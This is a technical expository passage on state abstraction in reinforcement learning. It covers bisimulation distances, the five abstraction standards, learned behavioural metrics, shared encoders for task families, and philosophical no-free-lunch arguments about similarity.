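The reward term is the difference between the two states' immediate rewards for action a. In the second term, W is the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance between the two distributions over next states, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The work of moving probability between two states is the amount moved times the distance d between them. For the button, only 0.01 of probability has to move, so the two states are close unless the outcomes are extremely far apart. Because the definition takes the maximum over actions, the distance between two states is set by the action for which they differ most.

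The distance d appears on both sides of the equation because W depends on it, so one can solve for it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Since γ is below 1, the distances converge to a unique solution. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) notes that the states at distance zero from each other form exactly the groups of the coarsest bisimulation. If all rewards are zero, all distances stay at zero.

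In the grid with reward in the right column and γ = 0.9, the distance is 9 between the left and middle columns and 10 between the right column and either of the others. A state's optimal value is the expected return of an agent that starts there and acts as well as possible. Ferns and colleagues proved bounds which imply that, with the weights used here, the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance d between them. In the grid, the optimal values are 8.1, 9 and 10 from left to right, so the middle and right columns differ by only 1 in value although their distance is 10.

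The bound is loose here because the maximum includes bad actions. A robot that always moves up stays in its column, collecting 10 in the right column and nothing in the middle one. A later variant by Pablo Samuel Castro considers only the actions of a particular policy. For the policy of always moving right, the distances become 0.9 between left and middle, 1 between middle and right, and 1.9 between left and right, which equal the differences in value. But these distances hold only for that policy, and a learning agent keeps changing its policy.

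Bisimulation distances are in units of reward and, unlike the bits in the information bottleneck, do not depend on how often a state occurs. In the earlier driving example, if hitting the rare pedestrian brings a large penalty, the distance between the road with the pedestrian and the empty road is large, and an encoder that preserves this distance must represent the two roads differently.

The distance also gives a guarantee for merging states that are only nearly alike. Rosas proves that the error in an agent's estimate of the optimal values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two quantities: how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and how far states are from the states that represent them, measured by a related distance. With γ = 0.9 the factor is 10, so small distortions can still lead to large errors. Rosas concludes that an agent should start with a coarse grouping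 and refine it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the error from merging.

Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012) point out in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* that the Wasserstein term makes the distance take a lot of computation. Every pair of states needs a separate optimisation for each action, and a robot with a camera has far too many possible images for that.

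### Five standards for treating states alike

Bisimulation preserves every prediction about rewards, but an agent may need only enough information to act well, so the same reward can allow several groupings of states. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) ordered five standards for grouping states from finest to coarsest, naming each after what the ignored details don't affect.

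Three of them use action values. Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, and Q*(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent acts optimally afterwards. Q-learning estimates Q* from experience. After each step, it moves the estimate for the code and action just used towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(φ(s′), a′),

the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action at the next code. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each standard guarantees. In the table, a plan is an optimal policy for the simplified problem whose states are the codes.

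| Standard | What merged states share | Plan made over the codes | Q-learning over the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model irrelevance (bisimulation) | rewards and chances of reaching each group, for every action | optimal | finds an optimal policy |
| Qπ irrelevance | the value of every action, under every policy that acts on the codes | optimal | finds an optimal policy |
| Q* irrelevance | the value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | optimal | finds an optimal policy |
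| a* irrelevance | a best action and its value | optimal | finds an optimal policy, though the estimates may not settle unless the agent explores by a fixed policy |
| π* irrelevance | a best action | can be suboptimal | can end with a suboptimal policy |

Each standard follows from the one above it and allows more differences between merged states. Suppose one state leads for certain to a reward of 5, and another leads with equal chances to a reward of 10 or 0. Bisimulation separates them because they lead to different groups of states, but Qπ irrelevance merges them because both are worth 5 on average. Q* irrelevance also ignores the consequences of later mistakes. It can merge a state that leads to a choice between 5 and 0 with one that leads to a choice between 5 and 3, since an optimal agent takes the 5 either way. States merged under a* irrelevance can differ in the values of their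 inferior actions, and states merged under π* irrelevance can differ even in the value of the best action.

The grid shows why π* irrelevance is risky. With reward in the right column, moving right is an optimal action in all nine cells, so π* irrelevance allows a single code for the whole grid. That code is enough to express an optimal policy, which is to always move right, but Q-learning can't find this policy. The code stays the same whatever the robot does, so the second term of the update is the same for every action. The reward depends on the column the robot is already in, not on the action it takes next. If the robot explores by choosing actions at random, it spends a third of its time in the right column, and all four actions get the same estimate of 1/3 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or about 3.3. Always moving right would earn 9.0 on average from a random starting cell.

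The code has merged the cells the robot should reach with the cells it should leave. This is a problem for Q-learning, which values an action by the state it leads to. A method that tries out whole policies and compares their returns would not have this problem, and Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work with π* irrelevance. So the right invariances depend on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. A representation for a finished policy may not need to include the robot's distance from its goal, but a value-based learner needs that distance to find the policy.

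### What carries over to another reward

Bisimulation's condition on transitions doesn't depend on the reward. So if the reward changes, the old grouping is still a bisimulation exactly when, for each action, all states in a group have the same new reward. Even then, the grouping may be finer than necessary.

In the grid, grouping cells by column also works for a reward in the left column or a penalty in the middle one. It fails for a reward in the middle row, because a robot that knows only its column can't tell whether to move up or down. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign a reward of 0 or 1 to each of the nine cells, and only 2³ = 8 of them are constant within columns. People certainly don't set all 512 tasks equally often, but the count shows how closely a grouping is tied to its reward.

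In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out that bisimulation keeps only the reward's causal ancestors, which are the variables that affect it directly or through other variables at later steps. The resulting abstraction therefore carries over only to rewards that depend on no other variables. In their example, a robot in a room with two doors learns an abstraction from a reward for opening door A. The abstraction omits door B, even though the robot could open that door just as well, so it is useless when the robot is later rewarded for opening door B.

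This rule assumes that an abstraction keeps or drops whole variables, but the coarsest bisimulation may keep only part of the information in a variable. Suppose a robot can't change the colour of a mug and earns a reward for lifting it only if it is red. The coarsest bisimulation then groups blue, green and white mugs together. A new reward for lifting blue mugs has the same causal ancestors, but the old grouping doesn't work for it because it merges blue with green. The rule holds only if the encoder keeps the full value of every ancestor, which is more than the original reward required.

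Wang and colleagues propose deriving the abstraction from the dynamics instead. They keep every variable the agent can influence and every variable that affects those, and drop the rest. In the example, they keep both doors and drop the clock. The resulting abstraction works for far more rewards than bisimulation does, but not for a reward for opening door A at one o'clock. They acknowledge this case and assume that such rewards are uncommon. They also accept that an agent able to solve every task could not omit any variable.

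Another way to prepare for new rewards is to learn from several old ones. Walsh and colleagues' algorithm samples source problems from a distribution, solves them and computes an abstraction for each. It then gives the target problem an encoder that keeps only the variables needed in at least one source problem. The agent still has to learn the target's values from scratch, but in a smaller state space.

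In their example, an agent moves through a small grid described by its coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Colour and counter can each take d values. One action changes the colour, at a cost that grows with the colour's present value. Another advances the counter at a fixed cost. Neither brings the agent closer to its goal. The choice of standard determines which variables the encoder keeps:

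| Standard | Variables kept | How the number of states grows with d |
|---|---|---|
| No abstraction | X, Y, colour, counter | d² |
| Q* irrelevance | X, Y, colour | d |
| a* irrelevance | X, Y | constant |
| π* irrelevance | X | constant |

Q* irrelevance keeps colour only because it preserves the exact value of an action that the agent should never take. π* irrelevance gives the smallest encoder, but planning with it produces a suboptimal policy in the target problem. Walsh and colleagues prove that the other standards in the table keep their guarantees after transfer if there are many source problems. With few sources or an unusual target, the chosen variables may not be enough.

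The coarser standards are also less robust to changes in reward. Take the state that leads to a certain 5 and the state that leads to 10 or 0 with equal chances. Both are worth 5, so the Qπ grouping merges them. If the reward of 10 rises to 20, the first state is still worth 5 but the second is worth 10, and the grouping is no longer valid. A bisimulation would remain valid after this change because the new reward is constant within every group.

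### Learning the distance with a neural network

A robot with a camera has too many possible states to list, so researchers train an encoder to map images to codes that are the right distances apart. The best-known early method is deep bisimulation for control (DBC), introduced by Amy Zhang and colleagues in 2020. DBC takes pairs of observations and adjusts the encoder until the distance between their codes matches the observed difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next codes. It models the predictions as Gaussian distributions, for which the 2-Wasserstein distance has a simple formula. The method was meant to make the encoder ignore anything in the image that doesn't affect reward, such as a video playing behind the robot.

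Papers on DBC and its successors reported good scores with distracting backgrounds, but the methods usually combined the distance with other training objectives, so it was unclear which part helped. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five such methods with two baselines that learn no distance. The comparison used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite, on 20 tasks where the agent receives physical quantities such as joint angles and 14 where it receives images. Varying the kind and amount of noise produced 370 configurations. The noise always evolves independently of the robot and never affects the reward, so it is irrelevant to the task by design.

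One baseline, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains its encoder only on the usual reinforcement learning objective. The other, DeepMDP, also trains its encoder by predicting the reward and the next code from the current code and action.

Returns alone don't show whether an encoder ignores the noise, so Luo and colleagues also measured this directly. For each observation, they generated others with the same underlying robot state but different noise, and drew further observations at random. If Pos is the average distance between the codes of observations that differ only in noise, and Neg the average distance between the codes of random pairs, their denoising factor is

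(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

It reaches 1 when the noise does not affect the code, and it is about 0 when changing only the noise moves the code as far as switching to a random observation does.

Two distance-learning methods scored best, SimSR on most tasks with physical quantities and RAP on most image tasks. But both baselines did well too, and DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods. SimSR also predicts the next code, which further tests showed was crucial to its success on noisy tasks. Layer normalisation, a simple rescaling of the codes, also mattered a great deal. On the harder of two tasks in which a robot finger turns an object, it raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000 and SimSR's from 885 to 917.

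To isolate the effect of the distance, Luo and colleagues trained separate encoders on data collected by a SAC agent, using only the distance objective. These encoders filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own encoding of the next observation. Adding the distance objective to the prediction objective generally brought no further improvement.

This is evidence against a training method, and it leaves the case for bisimulation itself largely intact. An exact bisimulation distance would be zero between two observations that differ only in such noise. The tested methods approximate other distances, which take less computation but lack this guarantee. For example, a distance tied to a policy can separate two images of the same situation if the policy reacts to the background. DeepMDP's two predictions correspond to the two conditions that define bisimulation: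 equal rewards and equal chances of reaching each group. The baseline that did so well was therefore trained toward the same grouping, without computing distances. Both conditions are necessary in principle, because a constant code predicts its own successor perfectly without distinguishing states that have different rewards.

Luo and colleagues also found that the greyscale video backgrounds used in most earlier work made the tasks hardly more difficult than clean backgrounds did, at least for the two baselines, so good scores on them are weak evidence of invariance. A harder test mixed the robot's physical quantities with noise through a random invertible matrix. This loses no information, but all methods got much worse as the noise grew, with DeepMDP and SimSR holding up best. None of the tests changed the reward after training, so they measure how well an encoder discards what its own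 task doesn't need, but not how much this hurts performance on the next task.

### The same task, learned in two ways

Bisimulation does not capture a common kind of similarity, in which two states match only after their actions are relabeled. In the grid with reward only in the top right corner, the cell to the left of the corner and the cell below it are mirror images, so moving right from the first has the same effect as moving up from the second. Bisimulation separates these cells because it compares states under the same action. A Markov decision process (MDP) homomorphism can match different actions. It pairs a map on states with a map on actions and requires rewards and transition probabilities to stay the same when both maps are applied together. In this grid, reflection in the diagonal through the corner reduces nine groups to six.

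In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) studied which states a network learns to represent as similar when it isn't explicitly trained to do so. They trained two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, on images of a labyrinth with six successive two-way choices, modelled on an experiment with mice. DQN learns action values, while PPO adjusts its policy directly with the help of a value estimate. The two networks had the same layers up to their outputs, and both learned to solve the maze.

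Halvagal and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity of the codes for every pair of positions in the maze. In DQN, positions that were equivalent under the homomorphism had similar codes, and positions that only shared a best action did not stand out much. In PPO it was the other way round. The two groupings can be told apart because they overlap little. Of all pairs, 2.4% were equivalent and 30% shared a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also equivalent.

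DQN also learns from stored past experience, whereas PPO learns from experience collected by its current policy. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third algorithm, SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from current experience like PPO. On a smaller maze, SARSA produced the same pattern as DQN, which suggests that the learning objective causes the pattern.

Of the five standards, PPO's codes lean towards π* irrelevance, and DQN's towards a grouping that preserves values. DQN may not be learning the symmetry itself, because Halvagal and colleagues observe that the values alone produce the same grouping in this maze. The word "invariances" in the title is also stronger than the measurement supports, because a readout may still distinguish two codes with high cosine similarity. In the pole-balancing task Cartpole and the video game Pong, the researchers could compare only mirror-image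 states. DQN again showed more similarity for mirrored pairs than PPO did, but the effect was slight in Pong.

Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether the difference matters for a new task. They trained agents on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong) for 10 million steps, then switched them to another with a new output layer. The switched DQN agents ended with a higher average score than agents that started fresh in five of the six pairings, and the switched PPO agents did so in one. Some of the gains were tiny, and each result is an average over only three runs. In the remaining pairing, DQN scored 5.9 on Pong after training on Space Invaders, compared with 11.8 when it started fresh. Halvagal and colleagues point out that Space Invaders has a left–right symmetry and Pong a top–bottom one, so DQN may have carried over an invariance that was wrong for the new game.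 They describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation, since they did not train PPO to encode the symmetry and see whether its transfer improved. The games also differ in their images and dynamics, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain or loss came from the change of reward.

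## One representation for many tasks: what it must keep and what that costs

The Atari agents carried over the invariances they learned in their first game. A designer who knows the later tasks in advance can do better by working out exactly which distinctions a shared encoder must keep. A task here means a question about the state, except in the later discussion of agents that face a stream of tasks, where tasks again involve rewards. A task family is the set of tasks that one encoder has to serve.

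### What a family of tasks requires

The common refinement of a task family puts two states in the same group exactly when each task in the family has the same answer for both states. Meng and colleagues call this grouping the family's task-relevant state and show it is the coarsest grouping sufficient for the whole family.

The common refinement is sufficient for every task because all the states in a group have the same answer to each question, so a readout can look up the answer from the group. No coarser representation is sufficient. Suppose an encoder is sufficient for every task and gives s and s′ the same code. Each task's readout then returns the same answer for both states. Since those answers are correct, s and s′ have the same answer to every question and belong to the same group. A sufficient encoder can therefore split groups, but it cannot merge states from different groups.

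Adding a task to a family can therefore split groups of states or leave them unchanged, but it never makes the required state coarser. Two states in the same group under the larger family agree on all of its tasks, including every task in the smaller family, so they are also in the same group under the smaller one.

An encoder that merges two states the family needs to distinguish makes some task in the family unrecoverable. Suppose the encoder merges s and s′, which belong to different groups of the common refinement. Then at least one task h in the family has h(s) ≠ h(s′). Any readout for h gives both states the same answer, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

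In the mug scene, answering only the shelf question requires dividing the states into 2 groups. Adding the colour question raises this to 8, and adding the question of whether the mug is upright raises it to 16. In eight of these groups the mug is on the shelf, and each contains 8 states, one for every wall picture. The other eight contain 24 states each, because they also combine the table, floor and windowsill. The shared encoder therefore needs 4 bits, half the length of the full description, and its output still stays the same when the picture changes or the mug moves between those three places.

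Adding a question such as "Is the mug red?" creates no new groups, because the existing ones already separate the colours, but adding "Does the picture show a harbour?" doubles the number of groups to 32.

The impossibility result shows that errors can occur, but not how often they do. Meng and colleagues point out that the error rate is positive only if the conflicting states occur with positive probability. If an encoder drops the mug's orientation, its output can't in general be used to determine whether the mug is upright, but this causes no errors if nobody ever tips the mug over.

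### What the surplus distinctions cost

A 16-group encoder keeps far more information than someone needs if they only want to know whether the mug is on the shelf. How many more labelled scenes this requires depends on the readout. A readout that learns each code separately can answer in every state only after every code has appeared in a labelled scene. If scenes arrive at random, the average number of scenes needed is:

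| Encoder | Codes | Labelled scenes until every code has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| On the shelf or not | 2 | 4.3 |
| Common refinement of the three questions | 16 | 87 |
| Full state | 256 | 1,568 |

With N equally likely codes, seeing all of them takes N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) scenes on average, because when k codes are still missing, the next new one takes an average of N/k scenes. For the two-code encoder, the first scene shows the mug off the shelf three quarters of the time, and a scene with the mug on the shelf then takes 4 more on average. In the remaining quarter, a scene with the mug off the shelf takes 4/3 more on average. The total is 1 + (3/4)(4) + (1/4)(4/3), or about 4.3 scenes. Sharing the encoder with two other questions makes the shelf question take about twenty times as many scenes to learn, though still far fewer than learning from full states.

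A readout that generalises across codes needs far fewer labelled scenes. Suppose the 16 codes consist of four bits (one for the shelf, one for orientation and two for colour), and the readout assumes the answer equals one of these bits or its opposite. That leaves eight candidate rules, and the first labelled scene eliminates four. It takes 4.1 scenes on average to eliminate all but the correct rule, which is no worse than with the minimal encoder. If the encoder also uses three bits for the wall picture, it has 128 codes, but the average rises only to 5.0.

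This saving depends on an assumption that happens to suit the question, and Meng and colleagues give a small example where it fails. The state is two fair bits, the task is to report their XOR, and the readout can only compare a weighted sum of the code's numbers with a threshold. If the code is the XOR itself, the readout is always right. If the code is the two original bits, it is right at most 75% of the time, even with unlimited labels. The two bits contain all the information in the XOR and more, but this readout can't compute the XOR from them. Keeping distinctions the task doesn't need can therefore reduce accuracy as well as increase the number of labels required.

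### Equal on the first task, unequal on the next

Meng and colleagues looked for these effects in trained networks. They trained all the encoders on the same source task, and trained some of them so that a small extra readout could also recover a chosen set of distinctions from the code. They then discarded the readouts used in training, froze the encoders and fitted a new readout for each new task. Their main score is the accuracy of the new readouts, averaged over training sets with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 labelled examples per group.

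The CIFAR-100 result mentioned at the start, a gap of 0.1718 on new tasks between encoders with nearly equal source scores, comes from this design. In the main experiments, the source task was to judge relations between pairs of inputs. When the source task was ordinary image classification instead, the encoders scored 0.7535 and 0.7602 on it, and the gap on new tasks fell to 0.0768.

In a more controlled experiment on rendered shapes, some encoders were trained to preserve the distinctions between three values, "match", "mismatch" and "unknown". The new tasks were rules about two such values, for example whether at least one of them is a match, and each test used a combination absent from training. With few labels, these encoders scored 0.1715 higher than plain encoders (95% confidence interval 0.0986 to 0.2591). With all available labels, the advantage shrank to 0.0241, and the interval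 included zero. The extra training therefore mostly reduced the number of labels needed. The plain encoders had probably kept much of the needed information, but in a form that was harder to learn from.

Which distinctions the encoders preserved mattered a great deal. In a related comparison with few labels, encoders trained on the real values scored 0.8356 and plain encoders scored 0.6491. The score fell by 0.5845 when Meng and colleagues replaced the values with random ones, and by 0.6576 when they shuffled the values among the inputs. Both results are far below the plain encoders' score, so a badly chosen auxiliary task was much worse than none. Even the real values slightly hurt performance on a different set of 1,004 new rules, the reversal reported earlier. That loss shrank from 0.0370 to 0.0028 when all labels were available.

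Meng and colleagues also varied how many distinctions the training preserved. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into broad classes of five, and the extra labels divided each broad class into one, two, three, four or five parts. Average accuracy on the new tasks rose at every step for two network designs, from 0.267 to 0.321 for ResNet-18 and from 0.281 to 0.326 for DenseNet-121. The gains are modest, but they appeared in both designs, and the team had fixed the procedure beforehand.

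When Meng and colleagues scrambled a frozen encoder's codes, accuracy fell gradually as the samples used more scramblings, from about 0.41 with one to 0.34 with two, 0.27 with four and 0.18 with eight, before collapsing when each sample had its own. They describe the information as still recoverable, and it is, for anyone who knows which scrambling each sample received, but the readout was not given that information. By their own criterion, a shared readout can be exact only if states that need different answers never have the same code. Unknown scramblings can give two such states the same code, which has the same effect on the readout as merging them.

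An ordinary frozen encoder applies one function to every input, so this problem shouldn't arise within a single system. It could arise in a database that mixes codes from different versions of an encoder.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose both the distinctions to preserve and the new tasks. The results support the theory's prediction about what happens when the distinctions suit the tasks, but they don't help a designer who has to guess the tasks.

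### Many questions, few bits

Answering every question in a large family exactly can require an enormous number of groups. Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, asked how short the code can be if a small error rate is allowed. Their tasks are yes/no questions from a known family, and states come from a known distribution. The encoder produces its code before anyone picks a question, and the readout may be wrong with probability at most ε for each question in the family. They call such a scheme a universal representation, although it is universal only for the chosen family.

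If ε is zero, the code must again preserve the common refinement. Its length in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different answer lists, rounded up, which is 4 for the three mug questions. For larger ε, the length depends on the family's dual Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d*. This is the size of the largest set of questions in the family for which every combination of answers occurs in some state.

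The mug family has four yes/no questions: "Is it on the shelf?", "Is it upright?", "Is it red or blue?" and "Is it red or green?" All 16 combinations of answers occur, so d* is 4. An infinite family of temperature thresholds, with questions such as "Is it at most 10 degrees?" and "Is it at most 20 degrees?", has a d* of only 1. No temperature gives "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and any two thresholds rule out a combination in the same way. The dual VC dimension therefore measures how freely the answers can vary together, which may have little to do with the number of questions.

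Hu and colleagues proved that, for ε up to 1/4, a code of at most 4d* log₂(1/ε) bits is always enough, whatever the distribution of states. They construct it greedily:

1. Put all states in one group.
2. Look for a question that a readout would still get wrong more than a fraction ε of the time if it gave the majority answer within each group.
3. Split every group by the answer to that question.
4. Repeat until no such question remains, and use the number of the group as the code.

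The proof that this stops quickly compares two rates of growth. If the best readout gets a question wrong with probability q, at least 2q bits of uncertainty about its answer remain. Each split therefore adds more than 2ε bits of entropy to the code, and t splits add more than 2εt. But t questions from the family can produce only a limited number of answer combinations, at most (et/d*) to the power d* once t is at least d* (here e is 2.718…). The entropy can't exceed the logarithm of that number, so

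2εt < d* log₂(et/d*).

The left side grows linearly in t and the right side only logarithmically, so the inequality eventually fails, and the procedure must stop before then.

Thresholds on a line show how large the saving can be. Let the state be a position x, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the family contain the question "Is x at most a?" for every a between 0 and 1. Any two positions lie on opposite sides of some threshold, so answering every question exactly requires x itself, to infinitely many digits. If an error rate of 1/16 on each question is acceptable, 3 bits are enough for all of these infinitely many questions. The line is divided into eight equal cells, and the code is the number of the cell containing x. For any threshold a, only the cell containing a is in doubt. That cell holds 1/8 of the positions, and the majority answer is wrong for at most half of them,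 so the error rate is at most 1/16.

If the greedy procedure always picks the question with the highest error, it reaches these eight cells after seven splits, first at 1/2, then at 1/4 and 3/4, and then at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Halving ε takes one more bit. If a state has several independent coordinates, each needs the same number of bits, so threshold questions about a position in three dimensions take 9 bits at this accuracy.

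A tolerance that looks small can still be too loose. The driving system described earlier meets a pedestrian in one image in a thousand. If ε is 1/100, the question "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" never causes a split, because a readout that always answers "no" is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The guarantee limits the overall error rate for every question in the family, so a readout can meet it and still be wrong in the rare states where a question matters most.

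The guarantee also covers only the code's length in bits. The theory assumes the readout is given the definition of the question and the distribution of states, so it can compute the majority answer for each group. Someone with only a few labelled examples of a new question still has to learn those answers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a short code doesn't limit the data needed to fit the readouts or the computation needed to find the splitting questions. If the distribution is unknown, their method for learning a code of this length needs a number of unlabelled samples that grows exponentially with d*. A second method needs far fewer samples but can produce a longer code.

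The size of d* also sets a lower bound on the number of bits. For every family, some distribution of states requires any encoder to use at least (1 − h(ε))d* bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. At ε = 1/16, that is about 0.66d*. For the family of all yes/no questions about the mug scene, d* is 8, the length of the full description in bits, so the savings come from restricting the family.

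Hu and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input from a few active features. They trained these on invented families with at most 64 possible inputs, without showing the networks any of the tasks. At least one tested setting met the error target in 479 cases, and none did in 91. The successful codes were typically one to three bits longer than the shortest code that identifies the input. Codes that long can preserve all the information in the input, so this is weak evidence that networks learn what they can safely discard by training on reconstruction.

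### Keeping what most tasks need

Another way to shorten the code is to accept failure on a few tasks. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that meets a stream of tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The tasks share the same states and actions, but their rewards and transition probabilities vary. His PAC ("probably approximately correct") state abstractions merge two states if they pass a similarity test, such as having nearly equal optimal action values, in at least about a fraction 1 − δ of the tasks. This removes distinctions that matter in fewer than roughly a fraction δ of tasks, whereas the common refinement keeps two states apart if even one task requires it.

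The agent can estimate these fractions from a sample of tasks. Abel shows that ln(2/δ)/ε² sampled tasks are enough, where ε is now the permitted error in the estimated fraction. With δ and ε both at 0.1, as in his experiments, that is about 300 tasks. The calculation assumes that the agent can apply the similarity test without error in each sampled task, which in practice requires solving the task first.

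Abel also bounds what the agent loses. Let τ be the most value that the similarity test can cost in a single task, and let V_max be the highest possible value. His proof argues that the expected loss is at most

(1 − 3δ)τ + 3δV_max.

(The printed theorem also multiplies the first term by ε, which the argument doesn't justify.) With δ = 0.1, the second term alone allows a loss of 30% of the maximum, though Abel expects the loss to be smaller in practice.

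This argument has a gap because it considers each pair of states separately, while a policy depends on all the merged pairs together. Suppose there are 100 equally likely tasks, and each requires the agent to distinguish a different pair of states. Each pair is then alike in 99% of tasks, so an abstraction with δ = 0.05 can merge every pair. Every task then loses the one distinction it needs, and the expected loss can exceed the bound. The method is safer when most tasks depend on the same few distinctions.

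Abel's most favourable experiments have that structure. In one, an agent had to reach a goal in one of three corners of a four-room grid. Each cell had a colour, and the agent could repaint the whole grid, but colour never affected the reward or the agent's movement. Abstractions learned from sampled tasks let the agent collect more reward than it did without them. In a larger grid without colours, the learned abstractions reduced about 200 states to about 150 and barely changed learning, while a hand-made abstraction that merged all the cells in each room ruined it.

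Even an abstraction that preserves a good policy can prevent an agent from finding it, as with the single code for the 3 × 3 grid. Abel proves this for R-Max, a standard algorithm that treats an action as highly rewarding until the agent has tried it often enough. His example has three states in a row, where the agent can go left, go right or stay, and the large reward is available only in the third state. The optimal action values in the first two states are close enough for an approximate test to merge them. R-Max then tries left, right and stay in rotation, so the agent moves back and forth between the first two states and never reaches the third. The learned model therefore has no transition from the merged state to the third, and R-Max can go on making mistakes indefinitely.

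### One encoder, several decoders

In image compression, a code can sometimes serve a second task without keeping more information about the image. A compressed photograph may have to both look like the original and let a classifier identify its contents. Engineers often train a separate system for each balance between these aims. In *A Theory of Universal Rate-Distortion-Classification Representations for Lossy Compression*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose (2025) instead fix one encoder and pair it with several decoders that reconstruct the image. Each decoder must keep the average squared error of its reconstruction and the remaining uncertainty about the label within set limits. The rate is the mutual information between the image and the code. The rate penalty is the rate one encoder needs to meet every decoder's limits, minus the rate needed to meet the most demanding decoder's limits alone.

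In the mug scene, answering all three questions exactly requires a rate of 3.81 bits and answering the colour question alone requires 2, so the penalty for sharing an encoder is 1.81 bits. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero in a much simpler case, where the "image" and the label are two correlated, normally distributed numbers. Recording the image more precisely reduces both the squared error and the uncertainty about the label. The targets differ only in how much precision they require, so a code precise enough for the most demanding one is enough for all of them. The count of heads was enough for every decision about a coin's bias for much the same reason.

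Real images have no such guarantee, so Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The codes were tiny, at most 4.75 bits for a handwritten digit and 30 bits for a house number. They froze an encoder trained with an emphasis on classification, then trained new decoders for other balances between classification and reconstruction. The reconstructions had squared errors close to those of systems trained from start to finish for each balance. But new decoders could not restore class information that an encoder had not preserved.

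The penalty in these tests is probably low because the two tasks need much of the same information. The strokes that identify a digit are also much of what a decoder needs to redraw it, whereas a mug's colour gives no information about its location.

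## No-free-lunch arguments and the reply that real tasks share structure

One encoder could serve both classification and reconstruction because the two tasks needed much of the same information. No-free-lunch results seem to show that we can't count on such overlap in general. In this section, a task is usually a yes-or-no question about the state.

### Counting the questions

A yes-or-no question about n states assigns an answer to each state, so there are 2ⁿ questions. An encoder that sorts the states into k groups is sufficient for a question exactly when all the states within each group have the same answer. There are 2ᵏ such questions, because each group can have either answer. Merging a single pair of states leaves n − 1 groups, so the encoder is sufficient for only half of all questions. The mug scene has 2²⁵⁶ questions, roughly 10⁷⁷, and the 16-group encoder for the original three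 questions is sufficient for 65,536 of them.

When an encoder loses a question, a readout can still answer it correctly in most states. If the encoder merges only one pair of the 256 states, the best readout gives a single wrong answer on each question it loses. Merging larger groups causes more errors. Suppose an encoder records only colour and location, which makes 16 groups of 16 states, and the correct answer in each state is decided by a coin flip. The best readout gives the majority answer in each group and is right in about 60% of states on average.

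The count also doesn't determine which states to merge. Satosi Watanabe published the reason in 1969 as the "theorem of the ugly duckling". A predicate is a property that each object either has or lacks, which is equivalent to a yes-or-no question. According to the theorem, any two different objects in a set of n share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ possible predicates.

To prove it, we can identify each predicate with the set of objects that have it. A predicate that both x and y have is a set containing x and y, and each of the other n − 2 objects may be in the set or not, which gives 2ⁿ⁻² sets. Another 2ⁿ⁻² predicates apply to neither x nor y, and the remaining 2ⁿ⁻¹ apply to exactly one. These counts are the same for every pair of objects. If the objects are states, merging any two therefore loses the same number of predicates, because the ones lost are those that apply to exactly one of the two.

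With two swans and a duckling there are eight predicates. The swans share two of them, "is a swan" and the predicate that all three birds have. The duckling and the first swan also share two, "is the duckling or the first swan" and the predicate that all three have. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls the conclusion that all pairs are equally alike absurd. As one way to avoid it, Blumson considers a sparse conception of properties, on which most predicates don't correspond to any real property.

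Someone still has to choose the sparse list of features, and that choice can change which of two objects counts as more similar to a third. Suppose a mug is either red or white and either upright or tipped. If the features are colour and orientation, a red upright mug differs from a white upright one in one feature and from a white tipped one in two. But we could replace orientation with the feature "red and upright, or white and tipped", which together with colour describes the mug just as completely. The red upright mug would then differ from the white tipped one in one feature and from the white upright one in two.

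### Similar in what respect?

Nelson Goodman reached a similar conclusion without a counting argument. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), he argued that calling two things similar means nothing until somebody says in what respects, and that the importance of those respects changes with the context. One of his examples is airport baggage, which a bystander may sort by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about ownership. Likewise, we can say which states an encoder should treat as similar only after we name the tasks.

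Goodman had earlier raised the same problem for prediction with the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for emeralds examined after that date. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, learning from experience requires distinguishing predicates that we may project into the future from those that we may not. Quine (1969) remarked that the intuitive way to distinguish them is by similarity, since two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones of different colours, but that a general notion of similarity has dubious scientific standing. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, later proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

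Goodman went too far in thinking that similarity was useless to science. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) defends similarity with psychological models that compare sets of features or positions in a geometric space. These models avoid Goodman's objection by specifying which features or dimensions count.

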